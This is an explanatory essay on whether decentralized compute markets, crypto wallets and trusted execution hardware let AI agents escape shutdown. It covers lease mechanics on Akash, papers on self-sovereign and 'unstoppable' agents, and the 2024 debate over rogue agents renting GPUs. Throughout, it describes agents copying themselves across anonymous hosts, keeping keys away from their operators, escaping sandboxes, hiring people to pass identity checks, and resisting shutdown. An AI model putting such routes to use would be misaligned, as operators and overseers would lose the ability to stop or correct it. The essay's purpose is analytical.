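# How decentralized compute and inference networks affect the ability to shut AI agents down

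## What an agent needs to keep running, and who can normally stop it

Decentralized compute networks are online marketplaces for computing power. On these networks, independent owners of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, rent out their machines or sell answers from models running on them. A shared set of software rules, called the protocol, matches buyers with sellers and settles payment, usually in cryptocurrency. No single company owns the hardware, and many of the networks are permissionless, meaning anyone who meets the protocol's rules can take part without a company approving their account.

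An AI agent is a model together with a program that lets it plan and act through software over many steps, for example to answer email, write code or trade. Whoever deploys an agent (its operator) expects to be able to stop it. The worry about decentralized networks is that a misbehaving agent could keep running on a stranger's machine after its operator tried to shut it down. Some researchers think the networks already give such agents a refuge. Others think they add little to the dangers of ordinary rented computers, and still others think that spreading AI across many owners makes it safer. Much of the disagreement is about what an agent depends on and who can take it away.

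### The parts of a running agent

The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. The agent program around the model is ordinary software. It stores the agent's memory and passwords. It also sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the next step the model proposes, and repeats the process. Javed describes a popular example, OpenClaw, in *Q1 2026 Report*, a review from the compute market Akash Network. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Discord and carries out tasks there.

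The model and the program each need a host, meaning whoever owns or runs the machine. The hosts are often different, with the program on a laptop or a small rented server and the model in a data centre. The agent also needs credentials, such as passwords and access keys for the services it uses, and money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's running costs into model calls, outside tools, server rental and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

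In an ordinary deployment, someone controls each of these parts and can withdraw it. The operator can stop the program, and the cloud company that hosts it can close the account. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can refuse further requests. Any service that issued a password can cancel it, and the bank can block the card. Qu and colleagues call termination "trivial" for such agents because ending the process or revoking the credentials is enough.

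Cryptocurrency makes it harder to cut off an agent's credentials and money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a bank asks for a passport or a social security number before it opens an account, whereas an account on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement) needs only a pair of cryptographic keys, which any program can generate. Nobody issues the keys, so nobody can cancel them, and Qu and colleagues conclude that no one can disable a wallet at the protocol level. But companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze balances in those tokens, and an operator who kept a copy of the key can empty the wallet. Qu and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which all copies of an agent share one wallet that the developer set up, and the developer can restrain the copies by withdrawing the funds.

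An agent that runs on a single machine stops when that machine stops, however much money the agent has.

### Closed models and open weights

The agent program needs little hardware. It spends much of its time waiting for the model to reply, so it can run on a cheap server almost anywhere. The model needs much more hardware. In *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, requests four processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and a graphics processor to run a small model, a version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters. The largest open models need many graphics processors at once.

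This difference matters because the model is usually closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet. If someone copies an agent program that uses a closed model to an anonymous machine on another continent, the program still has to send every step to the developer's servers. If the developer cancels the access key, the program keeps running but can no longer get its next step from the model.

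Resellers and backup providers can make an agent harder to stop. An agent can buy access to a closed model through a reseller such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers and, as Qu and colleagues note, accepts cryptocurrency. The developer may then see only the reseller's traffic and need the reseller's help to find the customer. The agent can also switch models. If it has credit with a second provider, losing the first may weaken or slow it without stopping it.

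The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights and cannot recall the copies. Anyone who holds stolen weights can also run them without the developer's permission. Only agents running on open or stolen weights are entirely outside the developer's control. These agents depend more heavily on hosts, though, because they need someone to supply graphics processors as well as a small server.

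| How the agent gets its model | Can the developer cut it off? | Who else can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, bought from the developer | Yes, by cancelling the access key | Host of the agent program |
| Closed model, bought through a reseller | Yes, but it may have to find the customer first | Reseller; host of the agent program |
| Open-weight model, bought as outputs | No | Seller of the outputs; host of the agent program |
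| Open or stolen weights on a rented machine | No | Host of that machine; host of the agent program, if separate |

### Markets, inference networks and pooled models

Decentralization has no agreed definition. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) of how the two fields meet, informally defines a decentralized system as one that no single entity or small cluster of entities can meaningfully control. It also warns that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralized in name only.

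On a decentralized compute market, hosts lease machines, or parts of them, to tenants, who decide what software to run. Tenants can run agent programs and open-weight models there.

A decentralized inference network sells only inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer. Hosts install the models, and customers send in text and pay for the output. Customers don't get a machine to run their own programs on, so an agent can use the network for answers, but its program has to run somewhere else.

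Pooled inference splits one model across machines with different owners. A large language model processes text through a series of layers, so four machines could each hold 20 layers of an 80-layer model and pass intermediate results from one machine to the next. This lets people jointly run a model that none of their machines could hold alone. Sending data over the internet between machines slows the model down, and if one owner leaves, that owner's layers are missing until another machine with the same layers takes over.

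An agent may combine these services. Javed describes Akash Agents, a platform that a community member built to set up OpenClaw and similar programs with one click. The agent program runs on machines from Akash's market and gets its answers from AkashML, a service that sells outputs of open-weight models. The user supplies an access key for each. The agent doesn't depend on a closed-model developer, but it does depend on AkashML, which issued one of the keys.

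In all of these arrangements, the AI model runs outside the blockchain, although people often describe it as "on the blockchain". Allen and colleagues explain that every validator, a computer that helps maintain the ledger, must repeat every calculation, so heavy work has to happen elsewhere. A well-run public blockchain does offer censorship resistance, the assurance that a user can always get a valid transaction recorded in good time. On a compute market, that assurance covers the record of the lease and the payments. The workload itself runs on a particular host's machine, which the ledger cannot keep switched on.

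### One lease from bid to closure

Akash's own documentation makes it possible to follow a lease through all its stages and to see who is present at each.

A tenant first needs a way to access the compute market. Akash Console is a website with email sign-up and credit-card billing, and it signs transactions on the customer's behalf. Console Air is free software that tenants run themselves with their own keys, according to Akash Network's *choosing your console*. The company behind the website could stop signing for its customers, but tenants with their own keys don't depend on it to sign. On 18 May 2026 Akash removed the own-key features from its website, and Beauchamp, in *Introducing Console Air*, assured users that their existing leases would keep running. Losing a website therefore removes one set of controls but does not stop the workload.

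An agent also needs money to pay for its leases. Since 23 March 2026, the Akash network has settled leases in ACT, a credit pegged to the US dollar. Tenants obtain ACT by card or by destroying an equal value of Akash's token, AKT. This change followed a governance vote, Proposal 318, so a vote can alter how tenants pay. A circuit breaker can pause the creation of new ACT, but tenants can then top up running workloads directly with AKT.

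The tenant posts an order stating the hardware it needs and the most it will pay, and places a deposit of at least about 5 ACT in escrow. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the order stays open for about five minutes and bids usually arrive within two. The tenant can limit the order to hosts that an auditor has vouched for, and no host has to bid. The other parties at this stage are the validators who record the transactions. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) puts their number at about 100.

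When the tenant accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease. The detailed description of the software then goes directly to the host and is not recorded on the blockchain. The host downloads the software and starts it, typically within a minute. In Osuri's example, the download comes from Docker Hub, a public software library run by a company that can remove items from it.

The tenant can be a program. Javed reports that AkashGuard, an entry in a February 2026 programming contest, checked running services every 30 seconds, closed any it diagnosed as failing, accepted a bid from a new host and waited for the replacement to start.

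While the workload runs, the escrow account pays the host with each new block of the ledger, about every six seconds. At 0.01 ACT per block, the workload costs 6 ACT an hour, roughly six dollars, and the minimum deposit lasts 50 minutes. Akash lists three ways for the lease to end. The tenant can close it and get the unspent deposit back. The lease also ends when the escrow account reaches zero, and the software stops immediately. Finally, the host can close it, which Akash describes as rare.

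A host needs little effort or justification to stop running an agent. Akash Network's *Lease Management* describes closing a lease with a single transaction that includes a reason code, and one of the four codes is "unspecified provider reason". The network does not then look for a replacement host. The tenant has to reopen the bidding, which an agent cannot do if its only copy was on that host's machine.

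Since June 2026, tenants have had some protection against sudden lease closure. Under the rule in Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, a tenant and host can agree on a notice period, by default between one hour and 30 days, during which the blockchain rejects any attempt by the host to close the lease. Without such an agreement, the host can still close the lease at once. Even with one, the host can stop the workload by unplugging the machine, which breaks the agreement but which the blockchain cannot prevent because the rule only controls the lease's ledger entry.

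Akash's token holders can change the rules for everyone by voting. Between 26 October and 2 November 2026 they voted, with 97.3% in favour, to move AKT to Solana, a larger blockchain; Daodu notes that moving the marketplace will take a separate vote. The Solana vote took a week, however, and a vote is not one of Akash's three ways to end a lease. The tenant, who may be the agent itself, and the host can stop a single workload quickly.

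### Hardware that keeps the host out

A host can normally read the memory of an agent running on its machine, copy the agent's keys or change its program. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, prevents this by encrypting what it holds in memory, so that the machine's operating system and administrators can neither read nor alter the work inside. Nvidia brought the feature to its H100 graphics processors in June 2024. Allen and colleagues cite a resulting slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

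Remote attestation lets a tenant check from a distance whether a host is really using the protected area. The processor signs a statement of which program it is running, and the tenant checks the signature before sending anything secret. Another party has to vouch for the processor. Akash Network's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution* assigns that job to a "Trusted Authority".

Akash now offers these environments to tenants who request them, but Akash Network's *confidential compute* page labels the feature experimental. Osuri acknowledges that requesting protection does not prove the tenant has received it. Akash's demonstration does not include attestation, and the company was still building the tools to make it part of an ordinary lease.

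Osuri goes too far in stating that encryption puts the data beyond the reach of anyone with physical access to the machine. Allen and colleagues report that current server designs gave up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed, and that the same data now always produces the same encrypted pattern. Researchers exploited this in an attack named TEE.Fail by tapping the connection between processor and memory. Allen and colleagues add that nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer working with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake environment. A determined host or government may therefore see more than the tenant expects.

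*Intel TDX Security and Side Channels*, a post on the forum of the blockchain firm Flashbots, describes TDX as protecting confidentiality and integrity "but not availability", so the host can still turn the machine off. However, a host who receives a complaint about a tenant cannot inspect the workload to see whether the complaint is true, and has to decide based on outside signs such as network traffic.

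The operator may lose more control than the host does. An agent can generate its keys inside the protected area and keep them there. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls such an agent "sovereign" because even the person who deployed it cannot extract the keys, inspect its state or sign in its place. An operator who builds an agent this way, and keeps no other means of control, can no longer withdraw its credentials or wallet, which are normally two of the easiest things to withdraw. Anyone trying to stop the agent would then have to rely on whatever control they have over the model or the machines.

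### What "cannot be shut down" can mean

Writers on this subject use the phrase for three different claims, and they need different evidence.

The mildest version is that no single party can stop the agent. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that pays for, moves and maintains itself without continuing human help, and that is "practically difficult" for any one actor to shut down. An agent with copies on five hosts in five countries would qualify, unless the copies all depended on one model provider or one wallet that someone else could empty. The five hosts could still stop it by acting together.

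A stronger claim is that nobody can stop the agent in time. According to Qu and colleagues, a family of copies persists if new copies start faster than existing ones are removed. An agent that doesn't copy itself can also act before anyone stops it. A host can close a lease with one transaction, but somebody must first work out which host to ask. If that search takes a day, an agent that needs an hour to do its damage will already have done it.

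The strongest claim is that nobody can stop the agent at all. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* comes close to this, describing an agent that never dies and only goes bankrupt, that anyone with a little money can revive, and that lasts as long as anyone keeps the blockchain running. A running blockchain would preserve the agent's money and records, but it would not run the model or the agent program. For those, the agent needs a willing host at all times, and whenever one host quits, the next needs usable copies of the agent's software, memory and keys. Allen and colleagues informally define decentralization as no small group having meaningful control, which does not guarantee any of this. Their definition supports only the mildest claim, and only for networks that are decentralized in practice as well as in name.

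## The case that these networks already give agents a refuge

People who hold this view argue that anyone can already buy everything an agent needs without giving a name, and that the people who could cut off the supply are too scattered to do so in time. Their argument doesn't require an agent to run forever. Qu and colleagues set out most of it, and they call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility that deserves analysis now.

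Qu and colleagues assume that models keep following instructions. They consider only agents that pursue a goal their developer chose, such as surviving or earning a steady income, and that never change that goal. The developer may since have lost interest, or may be happy with what the agent is doing. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on models developing aims of their own.

### From sponsored tool to self-maintaining agent

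Under their definition, a self-sovereign agent has four properties. Operational independence means it uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without a person supervising. Resource autonomy means it pays its own way without a fixed sponsor. Persistence means it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, and adaptive capability means it can change its behaviour or tools when conditions change.

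An agent can have the first property without the rest, so Qu and colleagues define levels leading up to all four. For example, an agent might write small programs for paying clients. At Level 1, its operator has opened all the accounts, pays all the bills, and can shut it down at any time. At Level 2, the clients pay into a wallet that the agent controls, and on average the income covers the running costs. The agent no longer needs its operator's money, but it still runs on one machine, or in one account tied to a person's identity, and whoever controls that machine or account can stop it.

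At Level 3, the agent rents more machines, starts copies of itself on them, and gives the copies its keys, memory and working rules. Shutting down one machine then removes only one copy, and the group survives as long as new copies are started faster than existing ones are removed.

Level 4 adds the ability to adapt. If the website where an agent finds its clients began to require a video call, every copy of a Level 3 agent would lose its income on the same day. A Level 4 agent would notice the drop, draft a change to its own code or strategy, test it, adopt it, and revert if results got worse. Qu and colleagues identify no single party who could stop such an agent. They call this "launch-and-detach", meaning that after release the agent funds itself, finds new hosting and repairs itself, regardless of what its developer now wants.

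They accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but argue that one is feasible because the components exist: wallets, model access that can be bought with cryptocurrency, tools that set up rented servers automatically, and agents that earn some money. Whether these components can be combined into a working self-sovereign agent is doubtful. They concede that small early errors build up over long tasks, and that agents which modify themselves can break things that used to work. But they wrote in April 2026, and the first problem is probably shrinking. Allen and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the length of task that leading agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

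Hardly any of this depends on decentralized networks. The servers at Level 3 can come from any cloud service the agent can pay, including an ordinary company's. A defender of the refuge view needs a further reason to think that decentralized networks would keep hosting an agent that ordinary clouds would remove.

### Five objections and how well the answers work

Of the five objections that Qu and colleagues answer, the most relevant to shutdown is that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent such agents. Qu and colleagues reply that centralized control "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent can spread across providers and countries, and a wallet makes it less dependent on any single sponsor.

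Both points are fair, but they show only that more parties would have to act. The reply doesn't establish whether those parties could, so to that extent it is only an assertion. It also fits badly with the paper's account of Level 3, in which controls that slow copying or speed up removal can make the family die out. Strong enough control therefore does affect existence. The slogan is right about attempts, since somebody could always launch another agent. But occasional new agents that each last a week are less worrying than one agent that nobody can remove.

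They also reject the idea that rare agents would be insignificant, noting that early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains all looked marginal at first and all had lasting effects. But botnets and blockchains had most of their effect after they had stopped being rare, which weakens the analogy. A better argument would start from what one agent can do, since a single agent that can break into a hospital's computers could do serious harm even if such agents were rare.

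Their reply about the law is well argued. Liability deters people whom a court can find and who care about the consequences. It does much less to deter someone who releases an agent anonymously, out of ideology or malice. Their examples do little to support this point, though. For example, Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a wallet and a large social-media following, has a well-known creator, the artist Andy Ayrey.

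They answer the objection about money by arguing that an agent need not earn all the time or be good at everything, since a profit in one narrow line of work may be enough. That seems right. They also predict that falling costs will let agents do more kinds of work at a profit.

The remaining objection is that developers have no reason to build something they can't control. Qu and colleagues reply that the main threats to an agent's earnings come from platforms that suspend its accounts or change their rules, so an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform should earn more reliably. This explains why a developer would want independence from platforms, but not why the developer would give up their own control. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with the developer, or to keep a private one and pay the developer a kind of tax. A developer with income at stake has a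 reason to keep watching the agent. Qu and colleagues add that some people may release an independent agent as an experiment rather than for profit.

### Unstoppable agents and anonymous machines

Allen and colleagues use a starker term, "unstoppable autonomous agents", for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might deploy one on purpose, or an agent providing an ordinary service might escape its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and copy itself.

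People who make this case expect severe harms. Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has shown that an AI can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws by itself. An agent released for harmless purposes could also do damage by accident, because its training rewards only roughly capture what its makers want. And agents with very different goals tend to gather resources and protect themselves, since both help with almost any goal. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

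Qu and colleagues describe a slower route to harm. An agent that learns from its results may find that fraud or spam pays better than honest work and gradually turn to it, and it could hire people online for physical tasks. They think good alignment training would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

On an ordinary platform, someone can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment. Allen and colleagues argue that nobody can do this in a decentralized setting, where transactions are final. They add that a bad reputation comes only after the damage and may not attach to anyone, because the person behind the agent can stay anonymous. This describes blockchain payments well but is too strong for rented machines, because a host can usually close a lease. However, no authority could close all of an agent's leases at once.

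The networks' more distinctive contribution is letting buyers stay anonymous. Allen and colleagues report tests in which models managed many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside servers but could not complete the whole process, and struggled with identity checks in particular. A permissionless network need not have an identity check. If the other steps keep getting easier, a network without one would be an escaping agent's best option. This is probably the best reason for singling out decentralized networks.

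Haseeb Qureshi, a venture investor in cryptocurrency companies, put it more bluntly in a claim that circulated around 1 September 2026, saying that wallets and permissionless GPU clouds already provide what a rogue AI needs. He has a financial interest in people believing that the sector's products work as advertised, although a reputation for sheltering rogue AI is unlikely to help sales.

Wallets contribute less to a refuge than his claim suggests. Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They say an agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning, and execution autonomy if it keeps running when people try to tamper with it or turn it off. A wallet provides neither. It lets the agent pay without asking a person each time, but an administrator can still switch off the server, so any refuge has to come from the GPU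 clouds.

There is also no known case of an escaped agent using these networks, although the market for them already exists. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists AI systems breaking into other people's computers and out of their own containment as things that have happened, but in October 2026 it still described full escape as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

### Why people build agents they cannot switch off

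Some developers give up the ability to shut down their agents because doing so makes the agents easier to trust. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people with experience of decentralized agents, mostly developers and founders, and analysed ten recorded talks by figures such as Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The main motive they found was distrust of whoever would otherwise be in charge.

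If a developer holds a trading agent's keys, investors have to worry that the developer will sell everything and disappear. They can stop worrying about this if the keys sit inside a trusted execution environment and nobody can extract them. One interviewee said people trust such agents because the agent holds the keys, "so it won't be dumped". Another valued continuity, because an agent keeps carrying out a policy as people come and go, and nobody has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a payment.

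A kill switch would again put the agent under the control of whoever holds it. But the models inside these agents make mistakes, and strangers can mislead them. In the Spore.fun experiment, in which agents issue tokens and produce successors, attackers flooded one agent's Twitter feed with posts about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. An agent that shuts out its developer may still be manipulated by anyone who can post where it reads. Hu and colleagues see a governance dilemma here, because the hardware that prevents a developer from stealing also prevents a developer from repairing a fault. Their comparison of ordinary and decentralized agents lists the kill switch for decentralized agents as "No by Default".

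This answers the objection about incentives better than Qu and colleagues do. A developer who can prove that they have given up control of an agent may attract money that they could not attract otherwise, so developers can have a financial incentive to make agents hard to stop.

Developers can still depart from the default, and some interviewees had. The Spore.fun team added a rule under which the server stops running an agent whose market value falls for two weeks. A member of another project accepted legal responsibility for an agent because the team controlled whether it stayed live. A game developer said that most of today's agents collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or model access. But a developer at a decentralized cloud company said it is very hard to prove that an agent has stopped for good and won't start again elsewhere.

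Hu and colleagues write that agents on this infrastructure can run forever as long as they can pay. Their interviews don't support that claim. They interviewed a small sample and found many participants through earlier ones. The interviews are good evidence of why builders want such agents, but they do little to show that the builders have succeeded.

### Agents that outlive their owners

Two speculative design papers from August 2026 describe agents whose operators never chose to give up control, or chose to give it up only at death. Each paper presents its idea as a draft technical standard. Botao Amber Hu, the first author of the interview study, co-wrote both, so they don't independently support that study.

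*Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes an imagined standard dated 2035. An agent can lose its owner when the owner dies, loses the keys, or is an online organisation whose members stop taking part. On a blockchain, a dead owner looks the same as a sleeping one, so the agent goes on trading, and nobody notices if its behaviour drifts. The paper calls such agents feral, after domestic animals that have gone wild.

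The paper then proposes rules and attacks them with the help of language models. The first rule is that every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. That requires proof of the owner's death, which attackers can forge, and it gives heirs a reason to want the owner dead. The paper then adds stricter identity checks. In the final attack, the agent hires people to pass those checks for it and invents a human heir, through whom it inherits ownership of itself.

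The game is useful for studying how ownership rules might fail, but it assumes that the agent will have a machine to run on throughout. The paper also concedes that some peripheral control would remain, since websites could delist a feral agent, token issuers could freeze its money, and services that supply it with outside data could refuse to deal with it.

Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, describe a will that starts an agent once witnesses confirm its author's death. The agent then carries out the author's wishes with money left to it for the purpose. Visitors to a public website can draft such a will and rehearse it in a simulation, but the project has never activated one. But Hu and Long claim that an agent can already buy its own inference. They point to Venice.ai, which sells answers from open-weight models for cryptocurrency and, they say, requires no account.

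Their treatment of money matters more to the refuge argument. The agent keeps its funds in an endowment and spends no more than the yield, so it never has to earn money. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about a dollar an hour for one cheap model, or roughly $8,800 a year. At a 4% return, a fund of about $220,000 would cover that indefinitely. A single large donation or bequest could therefore let an agent skip the hardest part of Level 2.

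The design also shows that money can't guarantee an agent keeps running. If its operator disappears, the agent goes dormant until someone else restarts it, and the protocol offers a rising bounty to whoever does. The bounty works only if somebody with a copy of the agent's memory wants to collect it. Hu and Long call the underlying blockchain "unstoppable in practice while contingent in principle", because it lasts only as long as people choose to maintain it. With thousands of maintainers, the blockchain is unlikely to stop, but the agent may depend on a single host.

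### The argument in steps

The case for a refuge depends on eight premises. Qureshi's claim that the networks already provide a refuge requires the first five to be true today.

1. Capable models exist that no developer can withdraw, and the networks have the hardware to run them.
2. The networks will sell that hardware, or the models' answers, to an agent without learning who or what is buying.
3. An agent can keep paying, from earnings, an endowment or gifts, with money that others cannot easily take away.
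4. An agent can move or copy itself to a new host without human help.
5. No single party can stop all of an agent's copies, and the parties who could do it together will not remove copies faster than new ones start.
6. Decentralized networks will keep agents that ordinary cloud companies would remove.
7. Some people will release such agents, or lose control of them, whatever the law says.
8. Even a few such agents could do serious harm.

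If all eight hold, decentralized networks give misbehaving agents somewhere to run that they would not otherwise have, and an operator who has lost control of an agent cannot count on anyone else to stop it.

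## The case that the networks add little to the danger

Sceptics can accept nearly all of the refuge argument and still doubt that decentralized networks make the world much more dangerous. They have three separate reasons, even if an agent might well rent a machine on such a network and stay there for weeks. First, the agent would stay small, because a few large companies own most AI hardware. Second, the networks depend on ordinary companies that governments can reach. Third, an agent that could use the networks could use many other computers too.

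### Most AI chips belong to a few companies

The point about hardware comes from work on compute governance, the idea that governments can regulate AI through the computing power it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make chips easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Large installations draw so much power that outsiders can detect them. Owners can keep people away from physical hardware. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Very few firms make the chips; TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs).

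In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies that rent out computing power help enforce AI rules, for example by disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. They rated closing a customer's account "highly feasible", since the company controls the machines. But they thought a company could not yet recognise a particular model, or a model behaving dangerously, without looking at the customer's code or data. A cloud company can therefore remove an agent quickly once somebody reports it, but may never notice it otherwise.

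Ownership has become more concentrated since those papers appeared. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns the most, with around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The other owners include smaller clouds that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, government-backed national projects, research laboratories, businesses that buy their own machines, and companies in China.

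The trend towards concentration may be reversing. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's five biggest customers provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and that its other customers led the growth.

For now, the five giants' lead makes it very hard for an outsider to grow large. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's top speed with an Nvidia H100's. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total above 15 million, so the 29% outside the five giants is equivalent to a little over four million H100s. OpenAI alone used about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year. To match OpenAI, an agent shut out of the five giants would need about 40%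 of everyone else's hardware, which it could hardly acquire unnoticed.

This is good evidence that an escaped agent won't outgrow the companies that build AI, but much weaker evidence that a small agent can't survive. A machine with eight H100s is about two millionths of the hardware outside the five giants, so nobody will notice its absence.

Sastry and colleagues recognised this limit, writing that individual copies of a model need relatively little computing power, which makes it "extremely difficult" to find the computers running them. They concluded that governments must also regulate how companies develop models, and they recommended exempting small-scale computing from the controls. The concentration argument is strongest for training large models and much weaker for an agent that only needs to run one.

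*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that developers train leading models in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile", because new methods let them spread training across distant machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that the largest cloud companies will keep their lead anyway, since they can adopt the same methods and have far more chips. That seems the more likely outcome while chips remain expensive.

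Having few owners also helps only if they can stop a workload. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes data centres in which AI agents run the systems that monitor and halt other AI systems. Each agent might stay within its own permissions while their combined actions defeated an order to stop. The paper works through an imagined system of five agents by hand, which shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is.

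### The networks depend on ordinary companies

A decentralized network still needs buildings, electricity and internet connections, which ordinary companies supply. Many of its users also need an exchange, a business that swaps tokens for ordinary money. Tenants use exchanges to buy tokens, and hosts use them to convert their earnings into money to pay for electricity.

viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026), a market report from a commercial directory, suggests how common such dependence is among GPU sellers of every kind. In July 2026 the directory listed 588 operators, and it could verify that 157 of them ran their own hardware on their own network. The report says that the other 431 sell computing power that sits on someone else's capacity.

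That claim is too strong, because by the report's own classification 218 of those 431 own their infrastructure and seem to lack only a network of their own. Another 108 are resellers or marketplaces, and the directory had not classified the remaining 105. The figures do support the narrower claim that most GPU sellers, whether or not they own their chips, rely on another company's network to reach the internet. The report gives no separate figure for decentralized networks, but a host with a few machines in a rented room is unlikely to be more independent than a commercial cloud.

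Large companies also depend on one another for computing capacity. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller clouds and then rents it to its own customers, while Meta has signed deals to use machines belonging to Google and CoreWeave. This layering gives more companies the power to stop a workload, but an investigator may have to go through several of them to find the machine running it.

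How much these dependencies help varies by company. An internet provider or data-centre owner can remove one copy of an agent by disconnecting its host, but only after someone has identified that host. Exchanges could act without knowing where the agent is. If the main ones refused to handle a network's token, hosts would struggle to spend their earnings and many would probably leave. But that would take time and hurt every legitimate customer, and an agent that already held tokens could keep paying any host still willing to take them. Closing a company-run website would achieve less, since tenants with their own keys don't need it.

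This dependence is therefore convincing evidence that the law can reach these networks. It is weaker evidence that anyone can stop an agent in time, because the precise measures require a search and the broad ones work slowly.

### An agent could run in many other places

If every decentralized network closed, an agent looking for GPUs would still have many sellers. viabandwidth sorts its 588 operators in 48 countries as follows.

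| Kind of operator | Number | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose clouds | 201 | GPUs alongside storage and other services |
| GPU-first clouds | 123 | Mainly GPUs, for AI and similar work |
| National and regional clouds | 80 | Capacity within a particular country or region |
| GPU marketplaces | 53 | Machines from many independent hosts |
| Data-centre landlords | 39 | GPUs alongside space for customers' own machines |
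| Managed AI platforms | 32 | Training and inference run on the customer's behalf |
| Distributed GPU networks | 30 | Pooled GPUs in many locations |
| Dedicated GPU hosts | 23 | Whole servers for one customer |
| Largest global clouds | 7 | Every kind of computing |

The distributed networks make up about 5% of the 588 operators on the list. Some of the marketplaces may also count as decentralized, but removing both groups would still leave 505 operators. Powerful chips are easy to find across the whole list, with 339 operators listing the H100.

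These counts of businesses don't show how much capacity each one has or whether it would accept an anonymous agent. The directory also makes money from sponsorship and has an interest in portraying the market as large and varied. Still, the count would have to be a very large overestimate for decentralized networks to be an agent's only option.

An agent may not need to rent computing power. A person who wants to release one can run it at home on a gaming computer if the model is small enough. Sastry and colleagues doubted that everyday devices could run the most powerful models, but noted that developers can often compress a large model to fit less powerful hardware. An agent able to break into computers could use other people's servers without paying.

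Mueller, a critic of compute governance cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes this argument furthest. He argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that regulators could govern all of it only by controlling every network of computers that can share work, which he considers unrealistic at best. He was objecting to regulating computing power in general, but if he is right, closing one kind of marketplace would accomplish very little.

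The substitution argument, that computers are available everywhere, is compatible with the concentration argument, that they are in a few hands, because the two apply to agents of different sizes. A small agent has hundreds of possible hosts, so the networks add little to its options. A very large one needs more hardware than the networks are likely to offer. The networks could make the most difference to agents in between, which need dozens of good GPUs and can't pass an ordinary cloud company's checks.

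### The 2024 dispute over buying computers

AI safety researchers debated much of this in 2024 but gave little attention to decentralized networks. On 31 May, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024) warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that the world was approaching a point of no return. He worried about AI systems that could copy themselves between machines, cover their own costs and adapt to attempts to stop them, and he wanted a treaty to prevent their spread.

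Richard Ngo, a co-author of the paper by Sastry and colleagues, replied that this was not a compelling threat. Rogue agents would exist at the fringes of society and have to evade constant attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less hardware. Ngo made an exception for superintelligent systems. For anything near human level, he was more concerned about the millions of AI systems that people would deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks. He accepted that it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power.

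Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, disagreed about the payments. Blocking them would mean policing everyone who bought or rented a machine with eight H100s, which he thought could be very difficult. He guessed that a powerful future model might take up five terabytes and fit on eight to twelve such machines. Hjalmar Wijk added that there were untracked GPUs all over the world and that he could rent them from many sellers with minimal identity checks. Another participant said they had rented three eight-GPU machines the week before without any check.

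Wijk's conclusion was narrower than Segerie's. He argued that roughly human-level rogue AIs might be hard to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. But he thought the world could keep them away from most GPUs, and he did not claim they could take over or even do significant damage.

Much of the disagreement is about how much the agent spends on compute, since Ngo's case is persuasive for an expensive agent but Wijk's is persuasive for a cheap one. Greenblatt's eight to twelve machines contain between 64 and 96 H100s, which would cost $1.1 million to $1.7 million a year at about $2 an hour for each chip, roughly the 2024 price. They could serve many copies of an agent, but their cost would come close to the "millions of dollars" at which Ngo expected law enforcement to take notice. An agent using a cheap model for about a dollar an hour would spend less than a hundredth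 as much.

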